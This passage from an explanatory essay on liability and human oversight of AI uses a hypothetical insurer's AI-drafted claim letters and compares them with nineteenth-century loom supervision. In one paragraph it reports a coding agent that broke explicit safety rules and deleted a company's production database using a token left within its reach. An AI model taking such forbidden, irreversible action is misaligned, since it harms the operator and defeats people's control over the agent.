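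Suppose the insurer pays its supplier £60,000 a year under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees. A fault in the product leads to 100 wrongful refusals, costing £300,000 to put right. The insurer can recover at most a fifth of that, and only if it proves that the supplier broke the contract. The supplier will reply that it told the insurer to have a human check the output. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in standard business terms, but they are reluctant to do so for large companies that could have negotiated.

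Outsiders can sometimes sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues mention, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim that the supplier of an AI screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether the supplier had discriminated.

The new EU Product Liability Directive gives injured people a stronger claim against software suppliers. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, as Blycha and colleagues note. A manufacturer can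 also be liable for a defect introduced later by an update it controls.

Proving that an AI system caused a particular harm can be very hard. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the directive helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court must then presume the defect or causal link, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption. The claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely, which takes more than a bad outcome.

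The directive would do little for the burst-pipe customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The water had ruined the floor before anyone wrote a letter, so the AI's mistake cost the customer only money. A patient whose cancer grew because diagnostic software missed a tumour would have a much better claim, even if a radiologist had signed the report.

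### When a signature carries a personal duty

Some employees are personally liable to outsiders. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a careless valuation of a house. His employer went bankrupt without insurance that would pay the claim, so the buyer sued the surveyor. The Court of Appeal held that he had personally owed her a duty of care and had to pay. A claims supervisor is safer because customers usually rely on the insurer's promise rather than on her professional skill. Many American states license claims adjusters, though, so a supervisor there may risk losing her licence.

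Lawyers have a clearer duty when they sign a filing. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments have a proper basis. Many lawyers have broken this rule by citing court decisions that generative AI invented, with plausible names and page numbers. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with such inventions. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, many involving people who represented themselves, and it was growing by a few cases a day.

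In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from one firm. One had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and hadn't checked them. Another led the practice group and had his name on the motions, but hadn't checked the citations either. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use.

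The group leader answered for a tool that a colleague had used, and the claims supervisor's manager might expect the same of her. But her job is harder. Anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, usually in a minute or two, while a wrongful refusal may cite a genuine clause. The group leader also had the authority to hold back a motion until someone had checked it.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

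The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight before anything goes wrong, but its detailed rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

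The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume that pointing to an organisation chart satisfies the rule on overseers.

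Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text isn't explicit. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

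*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers mainly responsible for ensuring that overseers are aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. In the claims office, a provider could put a warning about it on every screen while the insurer doubled the number of letters the worker had to check.

The duties in both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are:

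| High-risk AI system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI systems. Employers must now take measures to help staff who use AI learn about it, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it well enough.

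Even after those dates, the burst-pipe letter will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, describes the high-risk uses in insurance as risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. The law firm William Fry, discussing the Commission's draft guidelines, says systems used only for managing claims don't belong in that category. The supervisor's work could be covered if she moved to a public benefits office, because *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes systems for granting or denying essential benefits.

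EU data protection law may help the customer sooner. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where it allows them, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit agency was making such a decision when it calculated a score that a lender relied on heavily. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, read the case as a sign that a human who considers only the computer's result counts for little. A customer could make the same argument about a supervisor who had one minute and never opened the file.

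### The American position

The US government prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But it remains unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, possibly with nobody liable.

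Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, firmly opposes blaming the software. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared AI agents to tools and argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, we don't ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Companies may therefore need records of who authorised a task and what limits they set.

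Ferguson was giving his view of enforcement, and Brinsa (2026) stresses in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no court ruling or statute supports it yet. Brinsa also describes an incident that doesn't fit the tool comparison well. An AI coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke explicit safety rules and deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to delete the database, but the company had left a password-like token where the agent could find it, and the token allowed the deletion. The records in such a case would show what the company had permitted as well as what it had asked for.

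Ferguson's position means the insurer can't use "the AI did it" as a defence, but it doesn't settle how the insurer and the supplier should share the cost. The FTC has limited power over insurance, which the American states mostly regulate. Under a model law that many states have followed, refusing claims without a reasonable investigation is an unfair practice. If the insurer did this often enough, a state regulator could object to its six-minute system without first finding out who had missed the photograph.

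Congress is considering changes that would shift more liability to developers. Stanciuc describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to reasonably limit their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Easy to blame or able to help

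Chiodo and colleagues argue that it is often easiest to assign legal responsibility to a human in the arrangements where the human can do least. They borrow a distinction from the theory of computation, where a program may consult an outside source, called an oracle, as it runs. They treat the human as the oracle and focus on how often the program consults the human and whether the answer can change the result.

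If the claims supervisor can only approve or stop a letter, this is "trivial monitoring". If she chooses from several decisions the AI offers, it is an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", she and the AI pass the work back and forth with no fixed limit. For example, the AI might ask her whether the photograph on page 30 shows a sudden break, use her answer to select a clause, and then ask about the date of the leak.

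The last arrangement gives her the best chance of preventing the wrongful refusal, but it also makes the refusal harder to explain afterwards. She may have misread the photograph, or the AI may have asked a misleading question because of something she said earlier. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the human's answers affect what the AI does next, while its questions affect how the human thinks, so even a complete log may not show which of them caused the error. A court can easily see what the human did when she only gives a single approval at the end. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between responsibility and explainability unavoidable.

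The trade-off matters less to the customer than to the insurer, supervisor and supplier, because the insurer owes the £3,000 under either arrangement. A confused record makes it harder for the insurer to discipline the supervisor or recover money from the supplier. But an approval at the end shows only who approved the letter, not who caused the error, so a simple record can make it easier to blame the wrong person.

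Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the human a scapegoat, citing as their main example the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's software spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. She was criminally charged, but Uber was not. Chiodo and colleagues say that Uber escaped all legal liability, but Htin notes that it reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

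One proposed model for AI cases comes from English cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. A court could divide the cost of a wrong letter between the insurer and the supplier in the same way. But with proportional shares, the victim isn't fully compensated if one party can't pay, and Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers.

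### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Economists who study law often ask who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea of the *cheapest cost avoider* in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less. Under a related test from the American judge Learned Hand, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

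Suppose that 20 of the 400 weekly letters refuse burst-pipe claims, and that two of those refusals are wrong, each costing a customer £3,000. Spending an hour on each of the 20 files instead of six minutes would take another 18 hours a week and cost £540 at £30 an hour. If the longer check caught only one of the two errors, it would prevent a £3,000 loss each week, so Hand's test would require it.

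The supervisor can't hire someone to cover those 18 hours, but her manager can, for half the week. If she instead spends an hour on each of the 20 refusals within her 40-hour week, she has just over three minutes for each of the other 380 letters, and will miss more errors there. The supplier might be able to prevent the errors for less money. If its product misreads photographs for 100 insurers and a repair costs £200,000, the repair costs £2,000 per insurer, which is less than the cost of four weeks of extra checking.

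Htin uses similar reasoning to argue that developers should bear more of the burden, because building an understandable system once can cost less than making every customer struggle to oversee an opaque one. Htin would also treat deployers as negligent if they put a human in the loop without designing the job around what humans can do. This seems right for the claims office, although the party that can prevent an error at the lowest cost varies with the error. The supplier could do little if the insurer loaded last year's policy wording, while the supervisor can correct the wrong customer's name on a letter in seconds.

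Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives another reason not to rely on the supervisor. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little financial reason to prevent it. In a simple version of his model, a person spends *x* on care, and the probability of harm, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If they could pay for the whole loss *L*, they would choose *x* to minimise *x + p(x)L*. If they have only *w*, which is less than *L*, they minimise *x + p(x)w* instead, and so take less care than the size of the harm justifies.

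Suppose the supervisor has £12,000 in savings and could be liable for a fault that causes £300,000 of wrongful refusals. She could make the fault ten percentage points less likely by working unpaid evenings, at a cost to her of £5,000. That would reduce the expected harm to customers by £30,000 but her own expected loss by only £1,200. Even if she would also lose £17,500 in wages while looking for another job, the evenings would save her an expected £2,950, so she would still have no financial reason to work them.

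Many supervisors would do so anyway, out of conscience or pride. But the example assumes that extra effort helps, and it may not. If her employer fixes the number of letters and she already uses every minute, a bigger penalty can only make her refuse to sign, not check more carefully. Refusing would help customers if she were allowed to.

Vicarious liability avoids much of the problem of workers who cannot afford to pay damages, because the employer has more money and controls the pace of work. Firms may be unable to pay too, however, as a small AI supplier may have few assets besides its software. A contractual cap on liability has a similar effect on a rich supplier. If the supplier can lose no more than £60,000 to a customer, it has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to spend more than that to prevent a £300,000 loss to the same customer.

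### Insurance against AI errors

The company that insures the customer's house also buys insurance against its own mistakes. Professional indemnity policies have traditionally covered employees' errors, and many neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI under policies that don't mention it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. If the claims office's policy had such a clause, the office would have to pay the £300,000 from its own funds.

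Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured against poor AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses from AI mistakes. Armilla's policy was designed to pay when a system performed worse than expected, such as when its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for a single wrong answer. In the claims office, such a policy might pay if a software update doubled the number of wrong refusals, but not for the eight wrong letters the insurer already expected each week.

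Htin hopes that insurers will make AI safer by charging less to firms that take precautions. If checking the full file on burst-pipe refusals cost £540 a week and reduced the premium by £600, the claims office would have a reason to pay for the checks. But the insurer would need to know how many errors the supervisor misses, and a firm that has never measured this can't provide the figure.

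## What weavers supervised, and who paid for faulty cloth

Putting one worker in charge of machines that do the work of several people is much older than AI. During the nineteenth century, cotton mills replaced weavers who each worked one handloom with weavers who each minded two or more power looms. Power looms went wrong many times an hour, although people who compare these weavers with AI supervisors often say that one weaver could mind several looms because a loom's output, unlike AI's, didn't vary. Weavers could cope because the looms went wrong in only a few ways and at fairly steady rates, and because inventors found ways to make a loom stop when a thread broke.

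### The work left to the weaver

Woven cloth has lengthwise threads (the warp) and a crosswise thread (the weft) that goes over and under them. A loom lifts some of the warp threads, sends a shuttle carrying a bobbin of weft through the gap, and pushes the new thread into place with a comb-like reed. Weavers call each crossing of the shuttle a pick.

The economist James Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used payroll records, trade manuals and timings on museum looms to work out how American weavers spent their time. The first power looms took over the handloom weaver's movements, and also unwound the warp and wound up the finished cloth. The weaver still had to replace the shuttle when its bobbin ran out, mend broken threads and repair "smashes". A smash happened when the shuttle got stuck among the warp threads and the reed hit it, sometimes breaking hundreds of threads.

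Bessen estimated how many picks a loom made between these interruptions. At 130 picks a minute, the speed he gives for a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1835, his estimates come to:

| Interruption | Running time between interruptions | Time to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Bobbin runs out | 7 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Weft breaks | 28 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Warp thread breaks | 46 minutes | 1 minute |
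| Smash | 96 hours | 50 minutes, with helpers |

At these rates, each loom needed the weaver nearly 12 times per hour of running, so a weaver with two looms had to step in every two or three minutes.

A loom's output also depended on who was minding it. A new weaver might keep it running only 20% of the time, because beginners worked slowly, caused errors themselves and didn't notice trouble until it had spoiled some cloth. Humidity, temperature and the quality of the yarn also mattered, so the same loom's performance could vary from week to week.

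But the weaver met the same few problems over and over. About 70% of the interruptions in the table are empty bobbins, and a bobbin holds a known length of thread, so she could tell roughly when each one would run out. She couldn't tell which warp thread would break next, but she knew that one would break about every 45 minutes, and she knew what to do about it.

### From one loom to seven

Bessen's figures for American mills making similar coarse cotton cloth show how much the number of looms per weaver rose. The last column is that number multiplied by the output of each loom.

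| Year | Workplace | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | Handloom (estimate) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1835 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 1.84 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1855 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 3.43 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| 1901 | Three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

A weaver in 1901 therefore wove about as much as 25 handloom weavers, because she had about seven times as many looms and each produced more than three times as much per hour. The figure of 25 is the closest thing in weaving to a substitution ratio, but it overstates the jobs the mill saved because it leaves out the people who repaired the looms and inspected the cloth.

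Faster and better machines explain much of the increase over the century, but very little of it between 1835 and 1855. The Lawrence Company used the same looms throughout those years, yet output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth to inventions and other technical changes, and nearly all the rest to what the weavers learned.

The clearest evidence comes from 1842, when the Lowell mills began experimenting with more looms per weaver during a depression. In June, the Lawrence Company permanently moved its weavers from two looms each to three. They couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. After about a year and a half, the looms were back at their old speed and each produced nearly as much as before. Bessen thinks the weavers had learned to anticipate stoppages, catch problems earlier and plan their movements between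 looms. He estimates that the company lost about 15% of a year's output per loom because of the change.

The historians Caroline Ware and Hannah Josephson saw the same change as exploitation, with the mills simply making weavers work harder. Bessen replies that the weavers had the most reason to work hard in June and July 1842, before the company cut its pay per yard, yet output per weaver did not clearly rise until early 1844. He accepts that they may also have worked harder, but argues that the effort could raise output only once they had the skill.

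This convincingly explains how the weavers came to manage three looms, but it doesn't show that they got a good deal. By January 1843 the piece rate was 28% lower than a year earlier. A weaver who eventually produced 50% more cloth at that rate would have earned only 8% more.

Lancashire employers tried something similar in the 1930s, when they had each weaver run more of the existing looms instead of buying automatic ones. This "more looms" system led to resentment and strikes, and saved the employers little.

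Lowell's experience suggests that with practice, one worker can supervise more machines even if the machines don't improve. The hypothetical insurer could copy the mills by sending out fewer letters while its claims supervisor learns the job. But a missed thread soon showed in the cloth in front of the weaver, so she got plenty of practice at spotting trouble. The claims supervisor learns nothing from approving a wrongful refusal if the customer doesn't complain.

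### How a broken thread stopped the loom

When the weft broke or ran out on an early power loom, the shuttle and reed kept moving without producing cloth, and there was little to alert the weaver. Once she noticed, she had to wind the loom back, possibly by hundreds of picks, to the point where the weft had failed. The more looms she tended, the longer she was likely to take to notice.

The *weft fork*, a British invention of the 1830s, solved this. Brooks describes the mechanism in *Cotton Manufacturing*, a manual for the Lancashire trade. A small pivoting fork faces a grid beside the path of the shuttle. On every second pick, the weft should lie across the grid. If it does, it tips the fork and lifts the fork's hooked back end clear of a moving hammer. If the thread is missing, the prongs pass through the grid, the hammer catches the hook, and the fork pulls a lever that releases the starting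 handle and stops the loom. The Science Museum Group's *A power loom weft auto stop device* shows an example.

Brooks says the fork prevents ugly gaps in the cloth and allows the weaver to mind more looms. Bessen estimates that in a mill with four looms per weaver, the fork raised each loom's output by about 9% and made the weaver's time about 40% more productive, which suggests that the labour saving was much the larger benefit. Most American mills did not adopt the fork until the 1870s or later.

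Another device, the protector, stopped the loom if the shuttle hadn't reached its box at the end of a pick. This prevented many smashes, because the reed no longer hit a stuck shuttle.

A broken warp thread was harder to detect than a broken weft thread, because the loom had only one weft thread but about 1,800 warp threads in the cloth that Bessen studied. If a warp thread broke, the loom kept running and left a line in the cloth where the thread should have been. *Warp stop motions* solved this by giving every warp thread its own detector. AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)* describes a version in which each thread holds up a small strip of sheet metal. When the thread breaks, the strip falls and blocks a bar that moves back and forth underneath, which stops the loom.

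The Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda put both kinds of detector into a loom that his company sold from 1905. According to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, the loom's manual said that nobody had to watch it constantly, so one operator could run several. JSME's *Non-Stop Shuttle Change Toyoda Automatic Loom, Type G* explains that Toyoda's later Type G loom also changed its own shuttles without slowing down. Toyota, the carmaker that grew out of the loom business, traces its principle of *jidoka* to these looms. Under jidoka, a machine stops automatically when something goes wrong, so it doesn't keep making defective goods.

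The detectors also added work, because someone had to pass every warp thread through its detector before weaving could start, and the detectors made the threads more likely to break. Bessen found that in American mills making coarse cloth, this extra work largely cancelled out the gain, so few used warp stops before 1900. The alarms could also fail. Brooks warns that a bent weft fork may let the loom run on after the weft is finished, and that a badly set one may stop the loom when nothing has broken.

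### Faults that didn't stop the loom

Other faults never triggered an alarm, and the loom ran normally while weaving them. Brooks lists several, including uneven cloth from uneven yarn, marks left by bent wires in the reed, and raised lumps caused by a warp that was too slack.

Mills therefore employed a *cloth-looker*, who examined every piece the weavers finished. He reported each fault to the person responsible and set the bad pieces aside as "seconds". Some mills saved money by having him look at the cloth while a machine folded it, but Brooks doubted that this was wise, because the cloth-looker would miss some smaller faults.

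Textile makers still haven't solved the problem of faulty cloth. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes fabric inspection as still largely manual, and as slow and inconsistent because inspectors get tired and differ from one another. Industry standards allow a specified number of defects. Some carpet faults are visible only under particular lighting, according to *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026).

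The cloth-looker had one advantage over the claims supervisor. Every yard of a plain cloth should look the same, so he could scan 80 yards for anything different. The right decision on a burst pipe claim depends on the customer's policy and what happened in the kitchen, so the supervisor can't find a wrong letter by comparing it with the one before.

### How many looms one weaver could mind

By the 1970s, looms needed so little attention that engineers could work out the limit from how often they stopped. Trastelis (1978), in *Mathematical Man-Machine Analysis for a Weave Room with Collaborating Weavers*, a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, gives typical figures for a shuttle loom:

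| Reason for stopping | Stops per loom-hour | Minutes per repair | Repair minutes per loom-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken warp thread | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broken weft | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Slack thread and other causes | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.45 | | 1.04 |

If each loom needs 1.04 minutes of repairs an hour, a weaver who did nothing else could keep up with about 58 looms (60 ÷ 1.04).

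The weaver also has to walk between looms. Trastelis puts walking speed at 240 feet a minute. In a room measuring 200 by 100 feet, with 200 looms, the average distance between one stopped loom and the next is about 101 feet, which takes 25 seconds to walk. If each loom stops 1.45 times an hour, walking adds about 0.6 minutes of work per loom each hour and lowers the limit to about 36 looms per weaver. If she has her own block of 50 looms, a quarter of the room, the average walk is half as long and the limit is about 45.

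Even that is too many, because stops don't come one at a time. *Machine interference* is the output lost because one machine waits while its operator attends to another. Suppose that a weaver has *N* looms, that each runs for an average of *M* minutes between stops, and that each stop takes her an average of *T* minutes, including the walk. If both times vary at random (strictly, if they follow exponential distributions) and *r* = *T*/*M*, the share of the time when every loom is running is

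*P*₀ = 1 ÷ [1 + *Nr* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*² + *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)*r*³ + …]

where the series ends after the term in *r* to the power *N*. The average number of looms running is (1 − *P*₀)/*r*. With Trastelis's repair times and the shorter walk, *M* is 41.4 minutes and *T* is 0.92 minutes, so *r* is about 0.022. The formula then gives:

| Looms assigned | Average number running | Average number stopped | Share running |
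|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| 40 | 37 | 3 | 92% |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 85% |

Going from 40 looms to 50 adds ten machines but less than six machines' worth of cloth. Whether that's worthwhile depends on what looms cost compared with weavers. These figures fit well with Trastelis's report that weavers then minded 25 to 50 or more looms, up from fewer than 15 before 1950. In many mills, helpers took over any job that lasted more than a minute or two.

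Trastelis also built a computer model of weavers who share a room. With two weavers looking after 100 looms, it gave an average of 3.6 looms waiting, which looks far too low. The model assumed 154 stops an hour. At the average repair time, those would take up 110 of the 120 minutes two weavers have between them each hour, leaving about four seconds for each walk. Trastelis acknowledged that the model had not been checked against real mills or a simulation.

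Much of the interference arises because threads break at random, so several looms may stop at once while at other times the weaver has nothing to mend. Bessen points out that if looms stopped only at fixed intervals, as when bobbins run out, they would settle into a sequence, each stopping just after the weaver had finished with another. With Trastelis's averages, 39 of 40 looms would then be running instead of 37.

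When the weaver was overloaded, some looms stood idle. The mill lost output, but the idle looms made no bad cloth, and the manager could see that they had stopped. An overloaded claims supervisor may instead approve letters without reading them properly. The insurer still sends as many letters as before, so the overload isn't visible in the office.

The loom calculation also shows how much an error signal would help her. Say the AI stopped, as a loom does, whenever it was about to get a letter wrong. If that happened with 2% of letters and she took an hour to write each of those herself, she would spend an average of 1.2 minutes per letter across the whole workload. In a 40-hour week she could handle 2,000 letters, the work of 50 former claims handlers. Without a reliable signal, she has to check the other 98% as well.

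### Fines for bad cloth

When the cloth-looker traced a fault to a weaver, many mills docked the weaver's wages. In Britain, the Truck Acts regulated such deductions. "Truck" originally meant paying workers in goods instead of money, but by the 1890s the argument was largely about fines. The Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, told Parliament that until a new Act in 1896, employers had been free to fine workers without notice or limit (Hansard).

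Under the Bill for that Act, an employer could fine a worker only under a contract that the worker had signed or the employer had displayed on a notice. The contract had to list the offences and the amounts, and the fine had to be fair and reasonable. Another clause covered deductions for bad or negligent work. In the debate reported in Hansard, the MP G. Whiteley defended deductions in weaving sheds as some compensation for the cloth that children spoiled while learning. Another MP, J. Samuel, asked members to imagine being fined for every mistake they made.

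The weavers' unions opposed the Bill although it was meant to protect workers. John Rutherford, the MP for Darwen in Lancashire, explained in a debate reported in Hansard that the unions wanted to abolish fines and objected to a law that recognised and regulated them. Sir Charles Dilke, who also wanted abolition, replied that the unions had misunderstood and that the Bill made no fine legal that wasn't legal already. The unions may also have felt they could manage without it. Another MP said that 97% of cotton workers in north-east Lancashire were union members and that few deductions took place there.

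In March 1897 the Home Secretary exempted cotton weaving in Lancashire, Cheshire, Derbyshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire from the Act, according to The Gazette. In 1901 an MP complained that mills in Burnley were charging weavers a halfpenny per loom for oiling the machines. The new Home Secretary agreed that the practice existed, but said that factory inspectors couldn't intervene because the weavers had asked to be left out of the Act (Hansard, 1901).

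Older Truck Acts still applied. In 1926 a Burnley firm told a weaver to buy a piece of faulty cloth or lose her job. The Home Secretary accepted that this broke the law but only cautioned the firm, partly because the weaver had made faulty cloth (Hansard, 1926).

The leading case is *Sagar v Ridehalgh* (1931). Mr Sagar, a weaver in Nelson, Lancashire, had failed to mend a broken warp thread, and three yards of an 80-yard piece were unsaleable. The union's agreement with the employers entitled him to £2 5s 0½d, but the mill deducted a shilling. He sued and won in the High Court. A minister called that judgment "important and far-reaching", according to Hansard (1930), and an MP said it would affect thousands of textile workers.

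The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The mill had made such deductions for about thirty years, and the court held that they had become part of the contract. In its view, the agreed price was for good work, so the deduction measured what the work was worth.

Sagar's fault was the kind that a warp stop motion is designed to catch. On a loom without one, a weaver has to notice a single missing thread while tending other looms. But Sagar had admitted that he was careless, so the court didn't need to decide how much a weaver with several looms could reasonably be expected to see. He also lost only about 2% of the pay in dispute, while a claims supervisor who approves a wrong letter might lose her job.

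### The Bombay mills

Many Indian mills made the weaver take the spoilt cloth and deducted the price of good cloth from his wages. *Report on an enquiry into wages and hours of labour*, a study of the cotton mills around Bombay, records 31,956 such deductions in 18 Ahmedabad mills in the first ten months of 1926, from a workforce of about 5,000 weavers. That is an average of more than six deductions per weaver, at about 2.3 rupees each.

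Managers said they needed the practice to keep up quality. Weavers said they often had great trouble selling the cloth and usually got less for it than the mill had deducted. A few sold it for as much or more, and so escaped the penalty. In 1927 the Indian Tariff Board recommended that the mills give up the practice in their own interest, because the resentment it caused far outweighed any benefit to them. The Royal Commission on Labour in India later proposed only limiting the deduction to the wholesale price of the cloth.

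*Report on an enquiry into wages and hours of labour* quotes a committee that looked into a strike in Bombay in 1928–29 and examined whether the deductions were fair. The committee found that weavers constantly felt they were paying for damage they couldn't have prevented. Sometimes nobody really tried to find out whether a defective loom, bad yarn or carelessness in another department had spoiled the cloth, and employers naturally tended to decide in their own favour. Brooks's list of faults supports the weavers, since he blames uneven cloth mainly on uneven yarn, which the weaver didn't spin.

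The committee nevertheless thought it unreasonable to stop employers from recovering the cost of a weaver's negligence, so it proposed a procedure for disputing large deductions. Someone from the company and a representative of the weavers, who could be a union official, would examine the cloth together. If they agreed, the manager would have to accept their decision. If they disagreed and couldn't settle on an independent person to decide, the manager would make the final decision.

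The insurer could adopt a similar rule for the burst-pipe letter. Before reprimanding the supervisor, a manager would have to review the claim file with someone the supervisor had chosen. They would decide whether she had been careless, the AI had misread the photograph, or she had never had time to open it. The insurer should avoid a weakness in the Bombay committee's proposal, which let a manager from the company that would otherwise bear the loss break ties.

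## Why AI output varies and how the variation is measured

People who call AI inconsistent can mean at least four things. It may give different results for the same input, or for the same request in different words. It may do hard tasks well and easy ones badly. Or its behavior may change when the supplier updates it. A company that fixes one of these problems can still have the other three.

### Different results from the same input

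A language model writes a letter one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the burst-pipe letter has reached the words "the leak was", and "gradual" has a 51% chance of coming next and "sudden" 49%. If the insurer runs the same claim twice, it could get a refusal one time and a payment the other.

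A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the letter should come out the same every time, but it often varies.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

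A chip given identical work normally does these additions in the same order. But a supplier's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the additions. The decision on the burst pipe could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the AI at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also calls varying batch sizes the largest source of this variation. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect them, all 1,000 texts were identical.

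Rounding can change the chosen token only if the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed, all among the 4% with the closest scores. At that rate, a letter of 300 tokens has about a 43% chance of at least one change, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that everything after a changed word can also differ. Most changes probably just swap one suitable word for another. But if "gradual" and "sudden" are nearly tied, rounding can determine whether the customer gets paid.

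Suppliers can remove this variation by having the model calculate with more digits, but this takes about twice the memory and computing. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this, none of the model's choices changed. They also trained a model to favour its first choice more strongly. This reduced the share of school maths answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

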